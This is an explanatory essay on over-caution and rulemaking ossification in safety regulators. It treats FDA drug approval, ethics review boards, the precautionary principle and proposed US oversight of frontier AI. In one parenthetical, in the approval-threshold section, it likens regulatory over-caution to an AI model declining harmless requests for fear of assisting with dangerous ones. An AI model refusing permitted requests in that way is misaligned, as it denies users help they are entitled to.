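# Over-caution and procedural ossification in safety regulators

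## What safety regulators do and the two ways they err

A safety regulator is a public body with legal power to restrict activities that can injure or kill people. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration decides which medicines companies may sell, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration sets limits on hazards at work, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed civilian reactors since 1975. A regulator can fail by allowing dangerous things. It can also fail by refusing or delaying things that would have done little harm, or by losing the ability to change its rules as hazards change. Lawyers and economists have argued over this second kind of failure for decades, mostly about medicines, workplaces and nuclear power. People now raise the same concern about proposals to regulate advanced artificial intelligence.

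### Rules and licences

Regulators mainly use rules and licences. A rule binds everyone who does a certain thing, such as every employer who uses a certain solvent. A licence permits one applicant to do something that the law otherwise forbids. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, in the National Archives' text, governs how US federal agencies use both. Rulemaking is the process for formulating, amending or repealing a rule. Licensing is part of adjudication, in which an agency disposes of a single matter by issuing an order. It covers renewals and denials as well as first grants, according to the U.S. Code (2010). The definition of a licence includes permits, certificates, approvals, registrations and even exemptions, so a drug approval and a reactor operating licence are the same kind of legal object.

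The definition of rulemaking includes amending and repealing rules as well as formulating them. An agency that wants to delete a requirement must therefore generally follow the same procedure it would use to add one: publish a proposal, take public comments, then issue a final rule. In *The Administrative State, Inside Out*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein lists thirteen steps and says that the drafting alone often takes months and could take a decade.

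The effect of an agency's delay on the public depends on what the law permits in the meantime. Many activities are legal until a rule forbids them. Sunstein describes a 2007 statute in which Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to widen the area drivers can see behind their vehicles, with final standards due within 36 months. The resulting rule required rear cameras. Until it took effect, manufacturers could lawfully sell cars without them, so the longer the department took, the longer those sales could continue. A new medicine, by contrast, cannot be sold until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so a slower review keeps it off the market longer.

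The default also determines who must prove their case. If an activity is allowed by default, officials must make the case for restricting it and defend that case in court, whereas if the law requires a licence, the applicant must make the case for permission, usually at their own expense. Many fields mix the two. For example, anyone may build a car that meets the standards, but nobody may drive it on the road without a licence. Bodies that issue licences also make rules, because someone has to set out what an applicant must show.

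### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

A driving test is a small licensing system. Suppose its mission is to let competent people drive and keep dangerous drivers off the road. The examiner has to predict how a candidate will drive over the next ten years from half an hour behind the wheel, so the test has four possible outcomes.

| | The candidate would drive safely | The candidate would drive dangerously |
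|---|---|---|
| **The examiner passes the candidate** | Correct approval | Wrongful approval: a dangerous driver is on the road |
| **The examiner fails the candidate, or makes the candidate wait** | Wrongful refusal: a safe driver has to stay off the road | Correct refusal |

Judged by its own mission, a regulator makes a wrongful approval when it permits something it should have refused, and a wrongful refusal when it refuses or delays something it should have permitted. Delay counts because a competent driver who waits a year for a test is in the same legal position that year as one who failed it. "Wrongful" does not imply carelessness, since even a careful driving examiner who sees only half an hour of driving will make both errors.

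Rulemakers make the same two errors, but less visibly. An agency in effect approves a poisonous solvent if it never limits its use, and wrongly refuses a harmless one by banning it.

With a given test, an examiner can usually reduce one error only by committing more of the other. Suppose 1,000 people take a driving test, of whom 900 would drive safely and 100 dangerously. If the test fails 10% of the safe candidates and 80% of the dangerous ones, there are 90 wrongful refusals and 20 wrongful approvals. If a higher pass mark fails 30% of the safe candidates and 95% of the dangerous ones, wrongful refusals rise to 270 and wrongful approvals fall to 5. The harder test keeps 15 more dangerous drivers off the road but also turns away 180 more safe ones, or twelve for each dangerous driver. It is better only if one dangerous driver does more harm than twelve safe people suffer from not driving.

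The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to real regulators. Critics can't show that a regulator is too strict just by counting its wrongful refusals. Where a single wrongful approval could kill thousands, it might be right to accept hundreds or thousands of wrongful refusals to prevent one, in which case a regulator doing its job well would refuse many harmless things. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence (in the example, a longer or more realistic test), which costs money and may itself cause delay.

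### Over-caution, ossification, the ratchet and obstruction

Complaints about "bureaucracy" or "red tape" tend to run together several conditions that have different causes.

Over-caution is a lasting tendency to accept too many wrongful refusals in order to avoid wrongful approvals. In the driving example, an over-cautious regulator would keep the harder test year after year when licensing one dangerous driver does only as much harm as turning away five safe ones.

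An agency is ossified when procedure makes issuing, changing or repealing an important rule so slow and costly that the agency seldom does it. The definition is limited to important rules because agencies issue many trivial ones. The US Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, counted over 27,000 rules published by federal agencies between January 2013 and January 2025 (*Federal Rulemaking*, 2026). Only 1,177 of them, about 4%, were major rules, the class with the largest effect on the economy. An agency could therefore issue rules steadily while leaving its most important standards unrevised for decades.

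A regulatory ratchet is a process in which officials readily add requirements but rarely remove them, so the total keeps growing. Blanket obstruction is an end state in which the regulator refuses or stalls nearly everything, whatever its merits.

Over-caution and procedural ossification need not occur together. Ossification shows this most clearly because it has opposite effects under the two defaults. Suppose manufacturers start using a new solvent that damages the lungs, in a country where employers may use any substance that no rule restricts. If the workplace agency needs ten years to issue a limit, workers breathe the solvent for ten years. The delay amounts to a long wrongful approval, and an observer who looked only at outcomes would call the agency lax.

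In a licensing body, the same slowness leads to large numbers of wrongful refusals. Suppose the driving authority requires each candidate to change gear by hand, and learners move to electric cars, which have no gears to change. If the authority takes ten years to amend the rule, nobody can qualify during that time in the car they will drive. Officials in both bodies may have the same attitude to risk, and it may be a sensible one. The bodies differ in their default, which is whether an activity is allowed or forbidden until the regulator acts. Readers who are told that an agency is "ossified" therefore need to know its default before they can judge whether the public is getting too much protection or too little.

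An agency can also be over-cautious without being ossified. It might revise its rules quickly and competently every year but make them too strict each time. An ossified agency, meanwhile, might keep rules that were too lax when it adopted them.

Ossification alone does not explain the ratchet. If procedure made every change to the rules equally hard, additions would be as rare as removals and requirements would not accumulate. A ratchet works only if requirements are easier to add than to remove. US procedure leaves room for this. GAO lists interpretive rules and general statements of policy among the documents that agencies may issue without first taking public comments. An agency could thus add to what it expects of applicants through guidance, or through conditions on individual licences, while the formal rule underneath stayed hard to repeal. In nuclear power, it might also add requirements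 through backfits, the industry's term for orders to alter plants already licensed or under construction. A ratchet doesn't require anyone to be over-cautious at any particular moment. Each requirement may have been worth its cost when officials added it. The problem is the requirements that remain after they stop being worth it.

Blanket obstruction occurs mostly where an activity requires a licence. If the activity is allowed by default, a regulator can stop it only by banning it, so doing nothing does not stall it. A licensing body can obstruct by demanding more and more certainty, or by keeping rules that no new kind of application could satisfy. In the second case, its own staff may regret the result. The two problems need different remedies. Telling examiners to be bolder, for example, does not help if the obstacle is a gear-change requirement they have no power to waive.

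### When strictness becomes decay

A safety regulator decays when it serves its stated mission worse than it used to, or worse than it could. Firms that want permission will call almost any regulator over-cautious, and people who live near their plants will often call the same regulator lax, so neither complaint is evidence of decay.

The wording of the mission therefore matters, and it varies. Sunstein quotes three examples. Congress told the Secretary of Transportation that vehicle safety standards must be practicable as well as meet the need for safety. It told the Environmental Protection Agency to set air quality standards that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". The Occupational Safety and Health Act defines a workplace standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe or healthful employment. A vehicle standard that no manufacturer could meet would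 fail the requirement of practicability. An air standard that costs industry a great deal might be what Congress ordered, since the quoted wording includes a margin of safety but no mention of cost. Someone who thinks the margin too expensive may be right, but they are disagreeing with Congress and have not shown that the agency has decayed.

The two halves of the definition require different evidence. Showing that a body serves its mission worse than it did requires its record over time, with allowance for changes in what it was deciding. If approvals fall because applicants have begun to propose riskier things, the body may be working as well as ever. Showing that it serves its mission worse than it could requires comparing it with a realistic alternative, not with a regulator that has perfect foresight. The alternative could be a foreign agency with similar powers that makes fewer errors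 of both kinds, or a reform that cut delay without increasing the number of dangerous things approved.

The second half stretches the ordinary meaning of the word, because a body that worked badly from its first day has not declined. But leaving such bodies out would be worse, since bad founding rules are one way a regulator can come to refuse too much. Under the definition, a regulator has decayed whether it drifts into approving everything or into refusing everything. Some disputes will stay open whatever the evidence, because people can honestly disagree about how much safety Congress wanted when the standard is "reasonably necessary."

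### AI guardians

An AI guardian is an institution with the power to license, delay or forbid AI development in order to prevent catastrophe. As of December 2026, no body in the United States has such powers over frontier AI (the most capable models), though several arrangements partly fill this role.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer that takes part can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Nothing in that section of the order authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system. The order's terms create no licence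 for the government to withhold, but Conner could be right about the practice, since firms may not feel free to decline. This is hard for outsiders to tell because, when Conner wrote in October, the administration had not released the framework, and it was unclear even which models it covered.

The Commerce Department went further, using an existing power to place export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It lifted them on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns, as Brittany Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The US government therefore has some control over frontier models. But export controls govern who may receive a model, and a developer under such an order doesn't need permission to train the next one.

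The Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new task force on AI, adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Alina Maria Stan, 2026) reports that the first meeting included no discussion of new laws or rules, and that the task force builds on an accord between Trump and AI executives that Trump called "morally binding". California, New York and Illinois do have binding laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which are duties to disclose and prepare, without a general requirement to get permission.

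Proposals in Congress come closer. A House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Senate negotiators have been drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of models judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. By mid-September, they had not published the text and were still discussing how much power the government would have (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

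The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of these proposals (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It would license the outside organisations that assess the largest developers, but not the models themselves. The Secretary would have to justify a suspension order in a hearing. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. If officials missed that deadline, the developer could resume work on the model, whereas under a licensing law the developer would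 ordinarily have to keep waiting.

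## Over-caution, or refusing more than the mission requires

Any organization that can refuse approval, whether for medicines or AI models, has to decide how much risk is too much. A critic who calls its decision over-cautious needs a way to work out how much risk it should have accepted.

### The approval threshold

Suppose a product brings a benefit B if it turns out to be safe and does harm H if it does not, with both measured in the same units, such as years of healthy life. Let p be the probability of harm. Permission brings an expected benefit of (1 − p) × B and an expected harm of p × H, while refusal brings neither. Permission is right as long as the expected benefit is larger, which rearranges to:

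p < B / (B + H)

Suppose a product brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a harm of 40 if it is not. Its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm as long as the chance of harm is below 10/50, or 20%. A product with a 10% chance of causing harm should therefore pass, because its expected benefit is 9 and its expected harm is 4. If officials count lost benefits at a tenth of their value, they will treat the benefit as 1, and the threshold will drop to 1/41, or about 2.4%. They will then refuse that product and all others with a risk between 2.4% and 20%. In these terms, an over-cautious regulator is one whose threshold stays below the one its mission implies.

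The threshold also falls when the possible harm grows, and in that case the fall is justified. If B stays at 10 and gets full weight, but H rises to 10,000, the threshold becomes 10/10,010, or about 0.1%. A product with a 1% chance of harm then has an expected benefit of 9.9 and an expected harm of 100. If most applicants carry a risk above one in a thousand, an unbiased regulator will refuse most of them, so near-total refusal can be correct. Over-caution is still possible at these stakes, since officials who discounted the benefits to a tenth would set the threshold at 0.01%. But hardly anyone can tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, and disputes about such products are likely to be mainly about the size of p and H, not B.

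B and H have to carry the weights that the mission gives them, so officials who double H because Congress told them to are not over-cautious. Officials might also have the right threshold and overestimate p, which leads to the same refusals but calls for better evidence instead of different priorities. And real regulators can ask for another study before deciding. That is worth doing only if the result could change the decision, and if the improvement is worth the benefits that people lose while they wait. Officials who discount those benefits will ask for too many studies. (The same arithmetic applies to an AI model that declines harmless requests for fear of assisting with dangerous ones.)

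### Why officials may discount lost benefits

Even officials who care about patients can discount lost benefits, because these are harder to see than injuries. When an approved drug injures people, doctors and reporters can find the victims and trace the injuries back to the decision. When officials hold back a good drug, the people it would have saved die of their disease, and their families usually don't know that a treatment existed. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page on a website critical of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), adds that a wrongful approval tends to get corrected, because the injuries come to light and the drug leaves the market. A wrongful refusal produces no such evidence, because nobody takes the drug.

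Politicians respond to the victims they can see. Seidman's 1977 essay *The Politics of Policy Analysis* quotes the FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt, who could not find one congressional hearing in the agency's whole history that had investigated a failure to approve a drug. Hearings to criticise an approval had been so frequent over ten years that the agency had not tried to count them. According to *Drug Kingpin*, in Issues in Science and Technology, a bad approval can also end an individual's career, while a wrongful delay usually goes unnoticed.

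This is a good reason to suspect over-caution, but it doesn't prove it, because the FDA also faces pressure to approve drugs. Drug companies are in constant contact with the people who decide. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader told a Senate hearing that industry put a thousand times more pressure on the FDA than consumer groups did. Seidman points out that a theory of competing pressures can predict too much protection or too little, depending on which side the theorist thinks is stronger.

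The asymmetry also weakens when the victims of delay can identify themselves. People with AIDS in the 1980s knew that they were dying and knew which experimental drugs they could not get. Someone quoted in *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation* recalls that officials had been so absorbed in their public health role that they "didn't realize they were protecting people to death", and credits people with HIV with waking the agency up. The FDA widened access to experimental drugs for patients without alternatives and began accepting some drugs on fewer trials. (Dissatisfied patients' groups later won Right to Try laws, which let some dying patients seek unapproved drugs without the agency's permission.)

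### The 1962 drug amendments

From 1938, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in the United States had to show the FDA that the drug was safe. If the agency did not reject the application within 60 days, the company could start selling. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in Europe, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments. These required companies to prove that a drug was both safe and effective, gave the FDA control over trials in people, and ended automatic approval.

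The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known study of the results in 1973. He fitted a model of demand for new drugs to the years 1948 to 1962 and used it to predict how many new compounds companies would have introduced afterwards under the old law. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports that he predicted 41 a year and that the actual figure was 16.

A fall of 60% would be no loss if the missing drugs were useless, since the law was meant to weed out useless drugs. Peltzman checked this by looking at sales. If advertising had tricked doctors into prescribing worthless new drugs before 1962, sales of those drugs should have dropped as doctors learned from experience, but they barely did. Peltzman concluded that there had been little waste for the law to prevent and, by Seidman's account, estimated that it saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs. He put the losses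 at $300–400 million a year in benefits, because fewer drugs and less information reached the market, and $50 million from weaker competition. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

The FDA's witnesses rejected all of this at Senate hearings in 1973. They argued that the decline had begun before 1962, which Peltzman's model allowed for, and that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. The second claim would be a good answer if it were right, but Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, found that most academic lists of important drugs also showed a decline, as did at least one of the FDA's own earlier rankings.

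Grabowski and colleagues raised the more damaging objection that Peltzman had attributed the entire gap between prediction and outcome to the law, though other things changed at about the same time. Companies may have used up the easiest discoveries in the 1950s. Advances in toxicology would have made testing more expensive under any law. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers, and the economist Stanley Lebergott thought this fear would have reduced the number of adventurous new drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

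To separate these causes, Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which had access to the same science and had suffered more directly from thalidomide, but did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Assuming that regulation caused none of the British fall, they estimated that the American amendments multiplied the cost of each new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, more than a third of the total increase. The true effect may have been larger, since Britain had also tightened its rules in 1963 and British firms developed many drugs with American approval in mind. Peltzman seems to have been right that the law reduced innovation substantially, but wrong to blame it for the whole decline.

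### Thalidomide and the drug lag

Defenders of strict approval usually cite thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, kept the drug off the American market because the company had not tested it adequately. An over-cautious reviewer would have given the same reason for delaying a harmless sedative, and nobody could have told the two reviewers apart at the time. This is a good reason not to judge any single delay by how the drug turned out.

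Thalidomide is a weaker defence of the 1962 amendments, because Kelsey was applying the 1938 law. The Cato Institute (2024) notes that the main changes after thalidomide concerned effectiveness, and knows of no published study showing that drugs are safer now than they were then. This leaves out what happened in American trials. Seidman reports that doctors had received more than 2.5 million "experimental" thalidomide tablets and given the drug to about 20,000 patients, of whom 624 were reportedly pregnant. Ten babies were born with deformities as a result. Doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental. The amendments tightened control over such trials, so at least that part of the law had a safety justification.

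Critics of the FDA also had trouble naming the good drugs that Americans were missing. At the 1973 hearings, Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one. Peltzman replied that an economist was the wrong person to ask, and that many of the losses were drugs nobody had developed. He did mention practolol and oxprenolol, two heart drugs sold in Britain. Practolol's manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s after it had damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens.

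The pharmacologist William Wardell made the case better by examining the drugs one at a time. He compared the medicines introduced in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971, reviewed the medical evidence on most of them and surveyed doctors in both countries. He judged that Britain had gained more from getting effective drugs early than it had lost through side effects. The most striking gap was in heart medicine, where the FDA approved no new drugs between 1968 and 1972. Several staff members told Seidman that this was because one official with the power to block approvals distrusted whatever the companies said and thought there were already enough drugs on the market.

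That is about as clear an example of over-caution as the FDA's history offers. It was confined to one field and largely to one person, and the agency fixed it without a change in the law. Managers began removing bottlenecks in 1970. By 1974 Wardell was testifying that the agency had improved markedly, and the director of its Bureau of Drugs withdrew earlier denials that a lag existed.

Estimates for the agency as a whole are much less certain. *Quotations*, an online collection of economists' judgments about the FDA, cites a 1985 calculation by Dale Gieringer that delay caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade, while the agency's extra strictness prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties. Even the lowest estimate of deaths from delay is more than twice the highest estimate of casualties prevented. But the highest estimate of deaths is nearly six times the lowest, and such counts depend heavily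 on which delayed drugs the author includes and how many patients would have taken them.

In the podcast interview *Daniel Carpenter on Smart Regulation* (Conversations with Tyler, 2021), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter points out that much of the slowness critics attribute to the FDA came from legislation, including the 1962 amendments. Peltzman's figures are therefore evidence about whether Congress chose well, not about whether officials were stricter than Congress asked. The four years without a new heart drug do suggest that officials were stricter.

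### Reputation

In *Reputation and Power*, a 2010 history of drug regulation, Carpenter argues that the FDA's image of competence and vigilance was both the main source of its power and a limit on it. A former FDA employee who reviewed the book for Asterisk explains that the agency has several audiences, including Congress, patients, scientists and drug companies, each of which can support or damage it. Officials who want to keep their authority therefore have to satisfy all of them to some degree.

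In the summer of 1962, a bill that the FDA had helped to draft was foundering. Staff of the Senate subcommittee behind the bill leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide to the *Washington Post*, which published it in July. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the bill by October. The FDA had gained so much from one famous refusal that it had every reason to keep looking vigilant.

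Concern for reputation does not always make an agency stricter, because the agency responds to whichever audience can hurt it most, and that audience changes over time. Carpenter thinks the moral attacks on the FDA by AIDS and cancer patients in the 1980s changed its behaviour far more than economists' complaints about drug lag did. In 2004 critics attacked the agency for too little caution, after it had responded slowly to evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks and strokes. The share of Americans who thought it did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006.

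Some of the delay came from understaffing rather than over-caution. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 drug applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that review times were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional FDA staff. Any over-caution in the 1970s did not have to be permanent. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for reviews. The reviewer in Asterisk reports that the agency's headcount more than doubled between 2008 and 2019, that the drug lag has gone, and that the FDA has been the fastest drug reviewer in the world in recent years.

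Carpenter also defends some strictness for its own sake. Patients often cannot tell whether a drug cured them, so they and their doctors rely on the approval. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, after a senior official overruled the staff. Many insurers then declined to pay for it because they doubted it worked. In the formula, B depends partly on people believing the regulator, so a regulator that approves too easily reduces the benefit of everything it approves.

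This matters, but it could excuse almost any degree of strictness unless someone measures how much trust a given delay earns. *Regulator Status*, a blog post on Carpenter's work, objects that the FDA was known for its scientific prestige, not for weighing costs and benefits well. An agency could keep such a reputation while refusing far too much. Carpenter does accept that strictness can go wrong, and agreed in 2021 that the FDA had plausibly been too slow to allow COVID-19 tests.

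### How strict a drug trial should be

An FDA lawyer once told Seidman that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia. Revlimid, a slightly altered form of thalidomide used against blood cancers, has since reached the market and was the second-best-selling drug in the United States in 2019, according to the Cato Institute. A risk that was intolerable in a sedative is acceptable in a cancer drug because the benefit is so much larger.

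The usual standard of proof for a drug trial makes no such distinction. Researchers conventionally design a trial so that an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, whether the disease is mild or fatal. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what that chance should be for 25 of the most lethal diseases in the United States. The method and a full table are in an earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*

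The calculation puts a number on the harm from each kind of error. If the FDA rejects a drug that works, patients go on suffering from the disease. The harm per patient is the disease's severity on a scale from 0 to 1, which Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated from deaths and years of disability in 2010. If the FDA approves a drug that doesn't work, patients suffer side effects without any benefit. The harm per patient is then 0.07, the average severity of harm from medical treatment. Trials also cause harm, because some volunteers take a useless drug and everyone else waits for the result. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that a new drug was as likely to work as not, then searched for the trial size and pass mark that minimised the total expected harm.

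| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing an ineffective drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

For pancreatic cancer, the conventional standard is about eleven times too strict. The threshold formula gives a sense of why. With B at 0.71 and H at 0.07, approval is right unless the evidence leaves more than about a 91% chance that the drug is useless. For prostate cancer, where B is 0.05, approval stops being right at about 42%. (These figures are the chance that a particular drug is useless once the trial is over. The percentages in the table are the chance that a useless drug would pass.)

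For five of the 25 diseases, the best figure is below 2.5%, so the conventional standard is too lax. They are chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, diabetes, breast cancer, chronic kidney disease and prostate cancer. All five are common, and patients live with them for years on average under existing treatments, so a useless drug with side effects could harm many people who had less to gain from a new drug. The 2019 version gives ranges instead of single figures, such as 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer, and reaches the same conclusion. By this reckoning, a regulator that applies one rule to every disease wrongly refuses too many drugs for some diseases and wrongly approves too many for others.

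The exact percentages depend on the assumptions, including the chance that a new drug works, which may be below 50%. If only one in five pancreatic cancer drugs worked, and the trial stayed the same size, the same equations would give a best figure of about 14%, which is half as permissive but still far above 2.5%. The model also leaves out what drugs cost and the possibility that companies might submit weaker drugs if approval were easier. In practice, the FDA is more flexible than a uniform 2.5% suggests. The reviewer in Asterisk describes a growing willingness to accept small trials, and trials without placebos, for rare diseases and targeted cancer treatments. This flexibility is consistent with the calculation for the deadliest diseases, but it doesn't help with the five for which the standard is too weak.

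### Ethics review of medical research

Over-caution can also develop in bodies much smaller than the FDA. Most American universities and hospitals have an institutional review board, a committee that in effect licenses research on people. A study that falls under the federal rules cannot start until the board approves it.

Two deaths around 2000 drew attention to the oversight of medical research on people. Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in September 1999 in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer aged 24, died in June 2001 after inhaling the chemical hexamethonium in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. The following month, the federal Office for Human Research Protections suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins. The suspension lasted only days for many studies, but it covered a great deal of work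 unrelated to asthma.

Every other university could see that one bad approval might shut down its entire research programme, whereas a six-month delay by its board in approving a study would do it very little harm. This incentive is even more one-sided than the FDA's, because no organised patients press review boards for faster decisions. The deaths were not the only cause, since federal officials had already suspended research at Duke University in May 1999, four months before Gelsinger died, over failures of oversight and record-keeping.

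A project to prevent infections in intensive care became the critics' favourite example of what followed. Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins, persuaded about a hundred intensive care units in Michigan to follow a short checklist when inserting catheters, which included washing hands and cleaning the patient's skin. Bloodstream infections fell by up to two thirds. In late 2007, the federal office found that the project had broken the rules because the hospitals' boards had not reviewed it and nobody had obtained patients' consent or a waiver. The checklist contained only precautions that doctors already recommended, so it is hard to see whom the finding protected. After a public outcry, the office agreed in February 2008 that the work could continue.

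The physician Simon Whitney argues in *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023) that the system has come to block valuable research. Cases like Pronovost's make that believable, but they can't show how common the problem is, because critics collect the absurd decisions while the dangerous studies that boards stop get little publicity. Roche's death also shows why extra strictness can fail to prevent harm. Neither the researchers nor the board had found papers from the 1950s that linked hexamethonium to lung damage. A better literature search might have saved Roche, but longer consent forms and more paperwork for low-risk studies would not have. Officials eventually accepted part of the criticism, and a 2017 revision of the federal rules dropped annual re-review for many low-risk studies.

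### The precautionary principle

Some people defend a very low threshold on principle. The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that regulators should act against a possible danger before science has established it. A weak version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, says only that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions would forbid an activity until its proponents had shown it to be safe.

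In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein objects that the strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid inaction as well as action. In one example, a precautionary regulator would keep an untested drug off the market because it might kill people. But keeping it off the market might also kill people, and nobody has shown that to be safe either. Likewise, a government that rejects nuclear power as a precaution may end up burning more coal, which is also dangerous. If every option carries some risk of serious harm, a rule against taking such risks rules out every option.

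Sunstein argues that people find the principle workable because they notice only some of the risks. They focus on dangers that come easily to mind, and they give more weight to a loss from something new than to an equal benefit that never arrives. The public therefore shares the neglect of lost benefits that the formula describes in officials.

One reply is to confine the principle to catastrophic or irreversible harms, and Sunstein accepts a version of this. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued that extreme caution makes sense when nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the possible gains matter little compared with the possible losses, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. A new painkiller would rarely meet these conditions, because trials can supply the probabilities, and the worst outcome, though terrible for those it affects, is limited. The narrower principle would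 therefore leave most regulation to ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. It is also consistent with the formula, under which a threshold of 0.1% or lower can be right when H is enormous.

Even when confined, the principle cannot settle a choice between two options that could both lead to catastrophe. During the COVID-19 pandemic, every month without a vaccine led to many deaths, and a harmful vaccine given to hundreds of millions of people could also have killed many. Mulligan finds that the faster approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. The economist Tyler Cowen, interviewing Carpenter, argued that the FDA should have moved faster still. Carpenter thought that approval in May or June 2020, months before the trial results, would have been a disaster because tens of millions of people would have refused the vaccine. In surveys that summer, when the agency was under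 political pressure to rush out treatments, willingness to take a vaccine had already fallen by 10 to 15 percentage points. Both sides were trying to avoid a catastrophe, and the only way to choose between their policies was to estimate how many people would die under each.

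## Ossified rulemaking and the dispute over whether it exists

Officials who weigh risks correctly can still fail the public if they cannot turn their conclusions into rules. In November 1990, Donald Elliott, a law professor who also served as general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gave a talk at Duke University about delay in federal rulemaking, which he called "ossification", the medical term for tissue turning to bone. He later told Yackee and Yackee, for *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), that he probably chose the metaphor because his wife at the time was a medical student.

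*Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), by the law professor Thomas McGarity, popularized the term "ossification". McGarity argued that over the previous fifteen years courts, presidents and Congress had added duties to a simple procedure. As a result, he said, agencies were failing to regulate, taking too long, abandoning proposals, or setting policy by other means, such as guidance documents and orders in individual cases. Part of this complaint was older. In 1967 the Under Secretary of the Interior told Congress that inviting comments on every policy would expose the department to "interminable delays". Within twenty years of its publication, more than 350 articles and other legal works had cited McGarity's paper.

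### From proposal to final rule

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency making a rule need only publish a proposal, take comments, and issue a "concise general statement" of the final rule's basis and purpose. A court may strike the rule down if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", a test that was very lenient in 1946. *Optimal Ossification* (Nielson, 2018) compares the requirements added since then to barnacles on a ship.

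Suppose a workplace safety agency wants to limit exposure to a solvent that damages lungs. Much of the work comes before it publishes a proposal. Since a 1973 court decision, agencies have had to publish the data behind a proposal so that critics can check it. The final rule must also be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. If the agency proposes an exposure limit and the comments persuade it that sealed machinery would work better, it may have to issue a new proposal unless the first one raised that option. Staff therefore try to anticipate every form the final rule could take. In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012), the law professor Richard Pierce describes asking students to imagine leading such a team. They soon conclude that they would need thousands of hours and hundreds of pages.

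If the rule would affect the economy by more than $100 million, the agency must also estimate the costs and benefits of its proposal and several alternatives. In *Justice Denied*, McGarity (2013) told a Senate hearing that a thorough analysis can cost over a million dollars and occupy at least one employee for a year. Other statutes call for separate studies of the effects on small businesses and on state and local governments.

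The draft then goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that reviews important rules. President Reagan gave it the power to hold up major rules in 1981, and President Clinton set a limit of 90 days per review in 1993. Most reviews are short. Yackee and Yackee calculated that proposals took an average of 44 days to review under Reagan and 48 under George H. W. Bush. McGarity thinks the office does more harm through the rules that agencies never send it because officials expect a fight. This is plausible, but review times don't measure it.

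Once the agency publishes the proposal, it has to answer every comment that raises a material point. A controversial proposal attracts thousands of comments. Companies hire consultants to attack each detail, and the agency can't safely ignore any of their objections, since a court might send back the whole rule over one unanswered objection. McGarity has seen agencies ask for a second round of comments on the staff's summary of the first round.

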